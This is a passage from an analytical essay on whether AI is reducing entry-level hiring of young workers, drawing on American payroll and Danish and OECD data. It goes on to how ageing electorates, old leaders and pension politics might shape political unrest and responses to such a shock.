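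Falling birth rates are poor evidence of job loss. The Czech fertility rate fell from about 1.9 children per woman in 1990 to 1.1 in 1999, below Hungary's, even though Czech employment hardly declined. Japan's birth rate had been falling since the 1970s.

### Whether the jobs came back

In all four episodes, people who lost work could expect employers to need workers again eventually, though often not the same ones. Spain took about fifteen years to regain its pre-crisis number of jobs. Chinese output grew by around 8% a year throughout the layoffs, but new private factories hired young migrants from the countryside while laid-off workers in their fifties sold snacks or drove taxis. Most Hungarians who left work on disability pensions never returned.

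Japan's "employment ice age" is the closest parallel to job losses from AI, because companies cut jobs by not hiring. Unemployment eventually fell, but the good jobs did not return. Kondo, writing for VoxEU, found that people who entered the job market after the ice age had rates of employment and regular employment, and incomes, almost as low as those of the younger half of the ice-age generation.

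An AI shock would differ from these crises. Greece and Russia became poorer, which limited what their governments could pay, whereas AI would probably raise output. Greeks and Latvians could move to Germany or Britain because employers there were still hiring, but emigration would offer much less relief if AI reduced hiring in every rich country at once. Informal work might survive longer, since much of it is physical.

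Early retirement works best for workers close to pension age. If the pension age is 62, a government that retires a 57-year-old pays for five extra years, while one that supports a 27-year-old until 62 pays for thirty-five. In an ageing workforce, buying out the workers AI replaces is therefore relatively cheap if they are the older ones. If employers mainly stop hiring graduates, as they did in Japan, each graduate without a job needs support for seven times as long.

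## Employment data: which age groups AI is hitting

Supporting a graduate who never gets a job costs far more than retiring a 57-year-old early, so it matters which age groups AI affects. Industrial robots mostly took over factory work, and they spread fastest where ageing had made factory workers scarce. American payroll records suggest that generative AI, which writes text and code, mainly affects people in their early twenties. Employment in that age group has fallen, but economists disagree about how much of the fall AI has caused.

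### How ageing brings in robots

In *Demographics and Automation* (2021), Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that countries install more robots when their workforces age. They measure ageing by the ratio of workers over 56 to workers aged 21 to 55, and call the whole younger group middle-aged.

The process begins with physical work. Older workers do less welding, lifting and assembly, so the supply of production workers shrinks as a large generation passes its mid-fifties. Employers compete for those who remain, and production wages rise. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when

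W ÷ A > P,

where W is the production wage, A is how much a worker produces relative to a machine, and P is the cost of renting the machine. A higher W makes more firms switch. Their orders then give engineers a reason to automate further tasks, and the new machines spread abroad. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that fast-ageing countries exported more automation technology and patented more of it, but found no such pattern for other kinds of technology.

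"Demographics and Automation" mainly uses data on robots in many countries between 1993 and 2014. A rise of 10 percentage points in the ratio of older to middle-aged workers was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing explained about 35% of the variation in robot adoption between countries. In 2014 the United States had 8.4 robots per thousand industrial workers, Japan 13.8, Germany 17.1 and South Korea 19.7. If the United States had had Germany's demographic trends, it would have closed half of its gap with Germany in robot adoption.

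Robots could affect the age structure, for example by discouraging young migrants. To rule this out, Acemoglu and Restrepo used past birth rates as an instrument for ageing and found a very similar link between ageing and robot adoption. Current and future ageing predicted robot adoption but past ageing did not, as one would expect if firms buy machines to prepare for labour shortages.

A shortage of workers softened the harm from robots. Suppose a factory worker earns €30 an hour and a robot can do the same work for €33, so the firm keeps the worker. Then many of his colleagues retire. Without robots, competition for the remaining workers would push the wage to €36, but because firms can buy robots instead, it stops at about €33. The remaining workers earn less than they would have without robots but more than before their colleagues retired, and few people lose a job they wanted to keep.

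Automation did more harm in real factories than in this example. Exposure to robots pushed voters towards the radical right, and in Germany robots reduced the number of factory jobs open to newcomers. Because Acemoglu and Restrepo put a 22-year-old and a 50-year-old in the same group, they could not detect harm that fell only on the young. They did find that ageing raised productivity and lowered labour's share of income in the industries most open to automation.

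It is unclear whether ageing also speeds up the adoption of AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that it had no effect on the adoption of computers, which suggests that their mechanism applies to manual work. Something similar could happen in offices if small young cohorts made junior staff expensive. But young office workers do not seem to be scarce in the way that welders were. The payroll data below show no sign that AI-exposed employers had to raise young recruits' pay faster than other employers did, and young people's unemployment has risen relative to everyone else's.

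### What American payrolls show

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which processes payrolls for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They scored each occupation by how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up, sorted the occupations into five groups by exposure, and compared employment before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

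Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19.

Employment of young people in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, at firms in the data since 2018. The last column adjusts for the share of college graduates in each occupation.

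| Age | Most exposed minus least exposed | After allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Only the figures for the youngest group are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the one that controls for education is barely so. There was also no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 4%.

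Employers reduced the number of young workers in AI-exposed jobs mostly by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young workers left or lost these jobs fell after 2022, at least as much as in less exposed jobs. Base pay grew at about the same rate in exposed and unexposed occupations, although the data leave out bonuses and shares. Young Japanese people also lost out through reduced hiring during the employment ice age.

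Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which they pick up on the job. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. Records of how people use Anthropic's Claude model offer some support for this explanation. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand whole tasks to the model, by roughly 10% for each standard deviation increase in such use. The effect shrank steadily with age, to under 1% for workers over 40. Where people used Claude more as an assistant, employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster.

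### Whether AI is the cause

AI-exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and several other shocks hit office work around the time ChatGPT appeared. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and many technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, find that the decline began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

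Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Controlling for interest rates narrows the gap for the youngest workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 points, and excluding technology firms narrows it slightly. But their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

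The pandemic boom accounts for part of the fall. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020, lost that gain by November 2022, and have since fallen about another 17 points. A correction after over-hiring should have stopped near the old level, but this decline went on for more than three years, well after interest rates had peaked.

The early part of the decline may still have had causes other than AI. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after adjusting for each firm's overall hiring, the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs becomes significant only in 2024. A later start makes AI a more plausible cause, since the models of 2022 could do little office work unaided. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, also distinguishes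 between the earlier and later periods. It reports that unemployment since 2022 rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, so exposed workers as a whole have not done worse.

Remote work is another possible cause. New recruits learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, so firms that let people work from home may prefer to hire experienced staff. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explained much of the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring. In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Even among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and filing clerk, young people's employment grew more slowly where exposure to AI was higher.

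Adjusting for education changes the result most, halving the gap from 18 points to 9. There are reasons to adjust, since graduates who spent part of their degree in lockdown may be less well prepared, and employers may value degrees less for reasons unrelated to AI. But if AI mainly replaces what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as a range.

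The ADP sample also exaggerates the national picture. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's household survey, where it could easily be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau revised its population estimates.

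### Evidence from other rich countries

Denmark allows a more direct test, because researchers there know which employers use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs. They found the same decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But employment of young workers fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at other workplaces. Among workers who used chatbots, the data rule out an average effect larger than 2% on earnings or hours.

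This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, but it has two weaknesses. The records end in December 2024, only about a year after the decline became clear in the American estimates that adjust for firms' overall hiring. And a comparison between firms misses any effect that reaches all of them. For example, an employer without AI tools may put off hiring a trainee because it expects to buy them next year, or because it has lost customers to a rival that already uses them.

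The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries, concluded in its *Employment Outlook* that the role of language models in young people's difficulties "appears to be limited". Unemployment among young graduates had been rising relative to everyone else's since before the pandemic, and the trend did not change when firms began to use language models heavily, around the end of 2023. The trend in advertisements for jobs exposed to AI, including junior ones in the United States, did not change then either. The OECD thinks young people suffer most when hiring slows because many are looking for a first job or have fixed-term contracts, which employers end first.

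The OECD's averages could hide a loss in a few occupations if young people found work in others. That seems to have happened in the ADP data. Of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in November 2022, 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 were in less exposed ones. By June 2026, those numbers were about 51 and 47, for a total of 98 jobs. A graduate who couldn't get a programming job and now manages a shop does not raise the unemployment rate. She also counts twice in the 19% gap, as a missing programmer and as an extra shop manager, so the gap overstates how many jobs AI could have removed.

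AI's effect is hard to isolate in worldwide figures. Youth unemployment reached 12.4% in 2025, which the International Labour Organization (ILO) attributes to a combination of slow growth, weak job creation, geopolitical tensions and rapid technological change, according to Prothom Alo's *Global youth unemployment rises to 12.4pc amid weak job creation*. In Northern America the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 9.8% in 2025, according to HCAMag's *Global youth unemployment rises amid AI disruption*.

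AI has probably reduced the hiring of young office workers since about 2024, but by less than 19% across the whole economy, and researchers cannot yet separate its effect from a general slump in hiring. Other causes explain the age pattern less well than they explain the size of the effect. High interest rates and remote work could each hurt young people, but neither explains why the losses are concentrated in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI.

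### Whether older workers are next

The OECD found that from early 2024 to early 2026 the employment rate of people aged 15 to 24 fell, while people aged 55 to 64 accounted for two-thirds of the overall rise. Older workers are still doing well in most rich countries, but some evidence suggests their advantage may not last.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, analysed 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. They scored the tasks in each advertisement and found that senior jobs contained more tasks that AI could do than junior ones, and that employers changed their hiring for senior jobs earlier. For junior jobs, employers more often rewrote the duties as well. Advertisements don't show whom firms keep, so these findings are compatible with the payroll data. An experienced worker may be safe in her current job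 but struggle to find an equivalent one if she loses it.

In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed 1,435 German firms. Managers predicted that over the next two years AI would reduce their hiring of experienced workers, and reduce entry-level hiring significantly more. Rost and Stephany had expected them to predict an increase in experienced hiring. In an experiment within the survey, managers imagined a lasting need for extra staff. Those told the work was standardised were more willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior than those told it required judgement, by about half a point on a five-point scale. AI's effect on hiring therefore depends on the tasks as well as the worker's age, and AI systems are steadily taking on more complicated tasks.

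South Korea is ageing faster than almost any other country, and its young people have the most to worry about in the job market. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) reports that the country's big technology companies have largely stopped recruiting new software engineers in yearly cohorts. Advertisements for IT jobs fell 43% between 2023 and 2024, and only 4.4% of the advertisements were for beginners. According to the Bank of Korea, firms find it hard to cut wages and tend to protect senior staff, so the burden of adjustment falls on people they have not yet hired. Yu and Moon add that juniors who never do the simple work may not learn enough to replace today's seniors.

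Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, expects the pattern to reverse. In her model of a firm, AI first takes over routine junior tasks, and junior employment reaches its lowest point around 2027. As AI learns more of what experienced staff know, cheaper juniors using AI can do some of their work, and the junior share of staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. These figures depend on untested assumptions, above all about how fast AI acquires that knowledge. If she is right, the labour shock would shift from younger workers, who are the most willing to riot, to older workers, who are the most likely to vote.

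### How large the affected group is

A small young generation limits how many people a shock to entry-level jobs can reach. A rough estimate is

affected share of adults = cohort's share of adults × share in exposed jobs × employment gap.

The calculation below uses Japan and Niger, the oldest and youngest countries in this article's first table. People aged 15 to 24 are just under 11% of adults in Japan and about 38% in Niger. The calculation multiplies each figure by 0.4 to estimate the share aged 22 to 25, assuming that each year of age has about the same number of people. It takes Japan's exposed share from the ADP sample and, for Niger, uses the ILO's estimate, reported by HCAMag, that 6.1% of jobs held by people aged 15 to 29 worldwide are highly exposed. It applies the American gap of 19% to both countries.

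| | Japan | Niger |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, % of adults | 4.3 | 15 |
| Of these, % in exposed jobs | 57 | 6.1 |
| Employment gap, % | 19 | 19 |
| Affected, % of adults | 0.47 | 0.17 |

In Japan the group would be about 500,000 people. Both figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes everyone aged 22 to 25 has or wants a job. Exposed jobs make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the American economy. Most of the exposed jobs the ILO counts are in rich countries, so Niger's true share is probably far below 6.1%. The ILO's definition is also stricter, which exaggerates the difference between the two countries.

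If jobs in Niger were as exposed to AI as jobs in Japan, about 1.6% of Niger's adults would be affected, three and a half times Japan's figure. Age structure alone would account for that gap, because a smaller share of Japan's adults are young. At present, differences in the kinds of jobs people do outweigh this effect, so relative to the adult population, AI threatens more young people in old, rich countries than in young, poor ones.

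Half a per cent of adults is a small group. Spain lost jobs equal to more than 9% of its adults after 2008, about twenty times as many, before millions of people took part in the protests there. If Japanese employers kept the gap open for ten more years and nobody caught up, the affected group would grow from four birth years to fourteen, or up to 1.6% of adults. If the shortfall spread to everyone aged 22 to 64, roughly three-fifths of Japanese adults, it would reach about 6.5% of adults, or roughly two-thirds of Spain's losses.

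Most of the group would probably have other jobs, as the American data suggest. They would be complaining that they did not get the careers they had trained for, which makes them closer to Turchin's surplus elites than to the English labourers who lost their winter wages.

### Labour's share of American income

AI could also reduce workers' pay and benefits without eliminating many jobs. In 2026 these made up about half of US gross domestic income, several percentage points less than in the 1970s.

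The OECD's price data are consistent with this. Rising labour costs now contribute less to American price increases than before the pandemic, and rising profits contribute more. In the euro area, both contributions have settled at about their pre-pandemic levels.

AI is one of several possible causes of a falling labour share. The American labour share had been falling for decades before language models existed, and a boom in profits can lower it for a few years without any change in technology. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation lowers the labour share in the industries where machines can do the most, and if AI did much more of the economy's work, the same would probably happen on a larger scale.

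The fall in labour's share is still small by the standard of Turchin's stress index. With the share near 50%, each further percentage point lost reduces average pay relative to output by about 2%, if the number of workers stays the same. In the earlier example, relative wages had to fall by 32% to cancel the calming effect of ageing, which would take labour's share down to about 34%.

A falling labour share also spreads its cost over some 160 million workers, few of whom would notice a 2% loss while their pay was still rising. Many retired people even gain, because their pension funds own shares in companies whose profits are rising.

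## Old voters and old leaders

Retired people who own shares can gain from AI in the same years that graduates fail to find a first job, and in most rich countries people over 60 have far more votes than people under 30. Critics call this gerontocracy, or rule by the old. The word covers both old leaders and old electorates, and a country can have one without the other. Paul Biya was 92 when he won an eighth term as president of Cameroon in October 2025, and the country's median age is about 18. Germany has one of the world's oldest electorates, but the average member of its parliament is about 47.

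In *Why we need to break the grip of 'oldigarchy'*, an extract from his polemical book on American gerontocracy, the legal historian Moyn (2026) argues that old voters matter more than old politicians. He writes that if the voters and the wealthy are old, it may not matter whether the politicians are young.

### How old voters and office-holders are

The median age is about 48 for Americans entitled to vote and about 52 for those who do vote, according to estimates by Phil Keisling, a former secretary of state of Oregon, cited in The New York Times' *Older Americans Are Hoarding America's Potential* (2026). Moyn puts the median voter's age at 55 or 56 in elections without a presidential contest and at 65 in party primaries. The Nation (2025) gives an average age of 47 for American voters, but that figure probably describes a group similar to everyone entitled to vote, since it is so close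 to Keisling's estimate for them.

In Germany's federal election of February 2025, 42% of voters were 60 or older and 12% were under 30. These figures come from *Wahl zum 21. Deutschen Bundestag am 23. Februar 2025* (2025), a report by the federal election authority, Die Bundeswahlleiterin, which uses a sample of polling districts with 1.9 million eligible people. The median voter was 55 or 56, and so was the median person entitled to vote, because turnout differed little with age. It was 79% among people aged 18 to 20, 85.5% among people in their fifties and sixties, and 79% among people over 70. American voters are younger, but differences in turnout raise their median age by about four years.

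Turnout gaps between old and young voters can shrink quickly. The political scientist Achim Goerres analysed surveys from 27 European countries between 2010 and 2014. On average, 84% of people over 60 said they had voted, compared with 62% of people under 30. The gap was about 40 points in Britain and France, but there was none in Belgium, where voting is compulsory. In Germany, turnout among people aged 18 to 20 rose from 62.5% in 2009 to 78.8% in 2025.

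Pew Research Center puts the median age at 57.5 in the US House of Representatives that took office in January 2025 (*Age and generation in the 119th Congress*) and at 64.7 in the Senate. *Japan Lower House Election Winners Aged 54.7 on Average* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that six of the February 2026 winners were in their twenties and that the oldest was 85.

| | United States | Germany | Japan |
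|---|---|---|---|
| Median age of everyone | 38.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| People aged 50 or over, % of those entitled to vote | Just under 50 | 59 | 57 |
| People aged 50 or over, % of those who voted | Just over 50 | 59 | 64 |
| Typical age in the lower house | 57.5 | 47 | 54.7 |

Around 2021, Japanese people in their twenties voted at less than half the rate of those in their sixties. Germany's population is younger than Japan's, but its electorate is about as old, partly because its millions of foreign residents, who cannot vote in national elections, are younger than its citizens.

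The United States has the youngest voters of the three countries and the oldest legislators, so an old electorate cannot be the main reason for an old legislature. Raul Magni-Berton and Sophie Panel, who reviewed research on gerontocracy in 2021, point out that leaders are almost always older than the people they govern. Part of the gap exists because children cannot hold office. The median American is 38.7 and the median eligible voter is 48, which accounts for about half of the 19-year age gap between the population and the House. The usual explanations for the rest are that candidates need years to gather contacts, money and a reputation, and that parties reward long service.

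In *The Age Divide*, a report for two groups that campaign for electoral reform, Pocasangre and Wahl (2025) found that the age gap between legislators and the public is wider in the United States than in any other OECD country. They blame elections in which each party can put up only one candidate, so that a party cannot add a young candidate without dropping an older one. They doubt that politicians who refuse to leave are the main reason, because new members are old too, and the average candidate in a congressional primary is 51 or 52. Daniel Stockemer and Aksel Sundström compared parliaments around the world and found that young adults are under-represented almost everywhere, but less so where seats are proportional to votes and where people can stand at a younger age. Japanese candidates must be at least 25 to stand for the lower house and 30 for the upper house, and must put down a deposit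 of 3 million yen.

American campaign money comes from even older people. Adam Bonica and Jacob Grumbach calculated that the median donated dollar came from a 66-year-old and that donors aged 40 or younger gave 9% of the total, The Nation reports. It is harder to show that old legislators govern badly. Curry, a professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Roll Call (2026) that some of the more productive Congresses of recent decades were also among the oldest.

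### Whether old electorates shift the budget

The Diplomat's *The Risks of Japan's Aging Democracy* (2024) describes the usual expectation that politicians who want elderly votes will spend more on pensions and health care and less on education, research and digital infrastructure. In 2003 the economists Hans-Werner Sinn and Silke Uebelmesser calculated the age above which Germans would lose from pension reform, and predicted that most voters would be older than that after about 2016.

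Recent German politics fits their prediction. In December 2025 parliament fixed the standard pension at 48% of average wages until 2031, over the objections of young Christian Democrats who said their generation would have to pay for it. The governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats depend heavily on old voters. Together they had won about 59% of women over 70, compared with 39% of all voters (without the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party).

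Total spending on pensions is a poor measure of old people's power, however, because

spending on the old ÷ GDP = (old people's share of the population) × (spending per old person ÷ GDP per head).

Japan spends about 9% of GDP on old-age and survivors' benefits, and about 30% of its people are 65 or older, so spending per old person is about 30% of GDP per head. If only 20% of the Japanese were old and each received the same amount, spending would be 6% of GDP. Ageing raises the share of people who are old, whoever is in power. If old voters were using their numbers to win more for themselves, spending per old person should also rise relative to GDP per head.

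Vanhuysse and Markus Tepe tested whether ageing leads to rule by the old in a 2009 study of 18 rich democracies from 1980 to 2002. Ageing raised total pension spending but did not make individual pensions more generous, and they concluded that these countries were not sliding into gerontocracy. Their data end before the baby boomers retired, so they do not cover the years when old voters are most numerous.

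Comparing Japan with the United States also counts against a simple link between old voters and budgets that favour the old. According to OECD figures, which leave out schools, Japan spends about six times as much on the old as on families with children, and the United States about eleven times as much. But Japan has nearly three people over 65 for every child under 15, so it spends only about twice as much per old person as per child. The United States has roughly as many old people as children, so its ratio per person is still about eleven. The younger country therefore favours the old far more, at least outside schools.

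The evidence on schools is better because American states and school districts have populations of different ages and set much of their own spending. The economist James Poterba studied the states from 1960 to 1990 and found that when the elderly share of the population rose by 1%, spending per child fell by roughly a quarter of a percent. It fell more where the elderly and the children belonged to different racial groups. Amy Rehder Harris, William Evans and Robert Schwab repeated the analysis for school districts and found a much smaller effect. One likely reason is that good local schools raise the value of an older owner's house, while schools elsewhere in the state don't.

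Turnout in each age group also matters. Pocasangre and Wahl cite research by Graziella Bertocchi and colleagues, who found that higher turnout among young Americans led states to spend more on higher education. Leaders' ages may have a separate effect. Charles McClean found that younger Japanese mayors invested more in child welfare, while older ones spent more on short-term benefits for the elderly.

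The political economist Tim Vlandas argues that old voters also change what governments fear. Pensioners live on fixed incomes and savings, so inflation hurts them and unemployment mostly does not. He found lower inflation in advanced economies with more elderly people, and argues that older voters punish governments less for weak growth. If he is right, a government could lose few older supporters over a collapse in graduate hiring, even if those supporters felt no hostility towards the young.

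### Whether the old vote as a bloc

In *Ageing Democracies?*, a report from about 2017, Goerres rejects the idea that older people vote as a selfish bloc. He found that 73% of older Europeans wanted their government to reduce income differences. Support was 79% among the poorest 30% of older people and 62% among the richest 30%, and younger people's support differed by income in the same way. Income therefore predicts views on this question better than age does. However, these answers do not show that older people would pay more tax to help the young.

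Moyn thinks people grow more conservative with age. Goerres attributes almost all the difference between older and younger voters to cohorts, because people keep much of the outlook they formed when young and today's pensioners grew up in more conservative times. If Goerres is right, people whose careers AI blocked in their twenties will keep much of the outlook they formed then into old age. Someone aged 23 in 2026 will reach 55, about the median age of German voters today, in 2058.

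Family ties can also lead older voters to support policies that go against their own financial interest. Goerres and Tepe studied support for public childcare in 12 OECD countries and found that older people's bonds with younger relatives influenced their views. A grandmother who sees her daughter struggle to combine work and small children has reason to support public nurseries, even though she won't use them herself.

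Nor do the young need a majority to change an election. What a party can win from a group is

votes at stake = (group's share of voters) × (share of the group that would switch).

Suppose people under 40 cast 25% of the votes and 30% of them would change party for the right offer, while people over 60 cast 45% and only 10% of them would. A party could then win up to 7.5% of all votes by appealing to the young, but only 4.5% by appealing to the old. Something like this happened in Japan in 2025. The Diplomat (2025) reports that the two parties that gained most in the upper-house election, the Democratic Party for the People and Sanseito, owed their success overwhelmingly to young voters. The Democratic Party for the People had campaigned for higher take-home pay, but Sanseito is nationalist and hostile to immigration, so young voters' influence does not always lead to redistribution.

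### Pension reform as a cause of unrest

Cutting old-age benefits can cause unrest. In 1995, three weeks of strikes forced the French government to drop its planned changes to public employees' pensions. In 2010, millions demonstrated against raising the minimum pension age from 60 to 62, but the government raised it anyway.

President Macron raised the retirement age again in 2023, from 62 to 64. On 7 March, the largest day of protest, the interior ministry counted 1.28 million marchers, or 1.9% of the population, more than four times the Yellow Vests' largest turnout. The government had no secure majority, so it used Article 49.3 of the constitution, under which a bill passes without a vote unless parliament brings down the government. Protesters responded by setting fires and clashing with police over several nights. A motion of no confidence failed by nine votes, and Macron signed the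 law in April. The 2024 election left the government without a majority and in need of Socialist support for its budget, which led parliament to suspend the increase in December 2025 until after the 2027 presidential election.

Stowell, Zeng and Kugler (2026), in *Retirement challenges amidst demographic changes*, tested whether later retirement brings instability more generally. They used data on 41 ageing countries from 1980 to 2020 and an index that combines demonstrations, riots, general strikes, government crises, purges and assassinations. They removed guerrilla warfare and revolutions from it, because they regard these as activities of the young. They then estimated

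log(instability + 1) = country effect + b × (average age at which people stop working) + controls.

Stowell and colleagues include a country effect, so they compare each country only with itself, as Weber did. Their coefficient for years of work was 1.047 without demographic controls and 0.327 with them. They read the lower figure as about a third more instability for each extra year of work, though on a log scale it is nearer 39%. Instability was also associated with a larger share of people aged 55 to 64 who have or want a job (coefficient 0.234), and with a high or rising dependency ratio, the number of children and old people for each person of working age. On this evidence, ageing creates a grievance of its own rather than only calming a country down.

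The size of these effects is hard to believe. Stowell and colleagues read the coefficient on older people's participation as 23% more instability per unit. If a unit is one percentage point, the rise in Germany's participation from about 43% in 2000 to about 74% in 2020 would have multiplied instability several hundredfold. Either the unit is something else or the relationship does not hold over so wide a range.

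They also had no data on reforms and assumed that governments caused the changes in working lives, though people also retire later because they are healthier, better educated or in less tiring jobs. Timing is another problem, because workers strike when a government announces a reform, often years before anybody retires later because of it. The French plan of 1995 caused enormous strikes without changing anybody's pension age.

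Stowell and colleagues conclude that older people cause this instability because they are frustrated at losing benefits. In France that seems only partly true. The 2023 reform cost existing pensioners nothing, and polls found that they favoured it more than any other group did. An electorate with many older voters had in effect chosen a reform that spared pensioners. The people who stood to lose were still working, so the marches against the reform were mainly a protest by workers about their own retirement.

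To prevent such conflicts, Stowell and colleagues would hand decisions about the retirement age to an independent body like a central bank. They also point to Denmark, whose parliament voted in May 2025 to raise the pension age to 70 and ties later increases to life expectancy. The Danish rule is probably the safer model. French anger flared when the government skipped just one vote in parliament, and an agency that voters could not remove might provoke more.

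### Old leaders and war

In 2005 Michael Horowitz, Rose McDermott and Allan Stam compared leaders' ages since the late nineteenth century with disputes in which one state threatened or used force against another. Older leaders were generally more likely to start such disputes and to escalate them. In personalist dictatorships, where one ruler faces few checks, younger leaders were more likely to do so.

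Brooks and her co-authors found that old populations fight fewer wars, so an ageing country may combine a peaceful public with a more belligerent leader. Vladimir Putin was 69 when he ordered the invasion of Ukraine. The findings on old populations and old leaders don't prove much about age itself. Politicians tend to reach the top later in large, established states, which also have more rivals and larger armies. Leaders also grow old in office partly because they are ruthless, and ruthless leaders may start more wars at any age.

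### The last Soviet generation

By the early 1980s the members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, were about 70 years old on average, while the country's median age was about 30. Under Leonid Brezhnev officials could expect to keep their posts for life, partly as a reaction to Stalin's purges and Khrushchev's constant reshuffles. This security kept the elite united, and there was little mass unrest.

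Old age did not make the Soviet leaders cautious abroad. A handful of men made the decision to invade Afghanistan in December 1979, among them Brezhnev, who was 72, his defence minister, 71, and his foreign minister, 70. At home the leaders postponed economic reform while oil revenue covered the cost. Below them, the trained young men in Goldstone's account waited for promotions they never received.

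Brezhnev died in November 1982. His successor, Yuri Andropov, died fifteen months later, and Andropov's successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died thirteen months after that. In March 1985 the Politburo chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54. The Soviet Union dissolved within seven years.

The Soviet collapse is weak evidence that old leaders bring calm by storing up a crisis. The older generation of Soviet leaders never shared power and left its successors with many problems at once. But the break began at the top, when Gorbachev relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, and the 1986 collapse in the price of oil would have hurt a leader of any age. China also fits the theory poorly. Deng Xiaoping was 74 when he began the reforms that transformed its economy, and 84 when the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. He pushed old officials into retirement while keeping his own power, and that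 may have mattered more than his age. The risk in the Soviet case came from blocked succession, which can also happen under a leader who takes office young and stays for forty years.

Democracies with old populations are less exposed to this problem because voters can replace leaders without waiting for them to die. They could still face part of it if older people kept the good positions while AI eliminated the junior ones.

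### If AI takes the first jobs

Suppose employers keep hiring fewer young people because of AI, and a government proposes a tax to support those who lose out. Older voters will oppose it if they are selfish but accept it if they think of their families, because the people who need help are their children and grandchildren.

While the shock is small, the second outcome looks affordable. The estimate for Japan in the previous section put the affected group at no more than 0.47% of adults. Paying each of them €15,000 a year would cost

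0.0047 × €15,000 ≈ €70 per adult.

Each of them also has two parents and up to four living grandparents. Up to 3.3% of adults would therefore receive the money or have a child or grandchild who did, and hardly anyone would lose enough to campaign against it. If the shortfall spread to workers of every age, the estimate would rise to 6.5% of adults, and the same payment would cost nearly €1,000 per adult. Many more families would benefit, but taxpayers would have a reason to resist.

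Japan's employment ice age suggests that neglect is more likely than open refusal to help. Parents housed their adult children, so much of the cost never reached the state budget. The government did not start a programme to move 300,000 of that generation into regular jobs until 2019, when the oldest were almost 50. Family support can weaken the case for public help by hiding the problem from other voters, and it reaches only those whose parents have money and a spare room.

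Support for the tax also depends on who pays it. Moyn reports that over roughly two decades around 2000, the median wealth of American households headed by somebody over 65 rose 42%, while the median for those headed by people aged 18 to 34 fell 68%. A tax on the profits of AI would therefore fall mostly on older savers. Some who would give up €70 a year for other people's grandchildren would fight a tax on savings they meant to leave to their own. Moyn also notes that Trump's 2025 tax law cut welfare but spared the main benefits for the elderly, which is roughly what the selfish account predicts.

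Pensioners do have a selfish reason to want young people in work. Most rich countries pay today's pensions out of today's contributions, so

contribution rate = (pensioners ÷ workers) × (average pension ÷ average wage).

If there are 50 pensioners for every 100 workers and the pension is 40% of the average wage, workers must contribute 20% of their pay. If a tenth of the workers lost their jobs to AI, the rate would have to rise to about 22%, or pensions would have to fall by a tenth. Higher output would not help the pension fund if the gains went to profits exempt from contributions.

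The size of the shock could change which side older voters take. A few hundred thousand missing entry-level jobs barely affect pensions, so older voters can overlook them unless their own grandchildren are affected. Millions of missing jobs would threaten pensions, and older voters could then have as much reason as younger ones to support taxing the firms that replaced workers. The revenue might still go to pensions first.

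## Surveys: who protests, and what each age group wants done about AI

Counts of demonstrations reveal little about people who don't protest, such as an older voter who wants AI firms taxed but only votes for a party that promises it. Surveys cover both protesters and non-protesters. Some record whether people have protested, and many now record what people want governments to do about AI, but few record both for the same people.

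### Whether people protest less as they age

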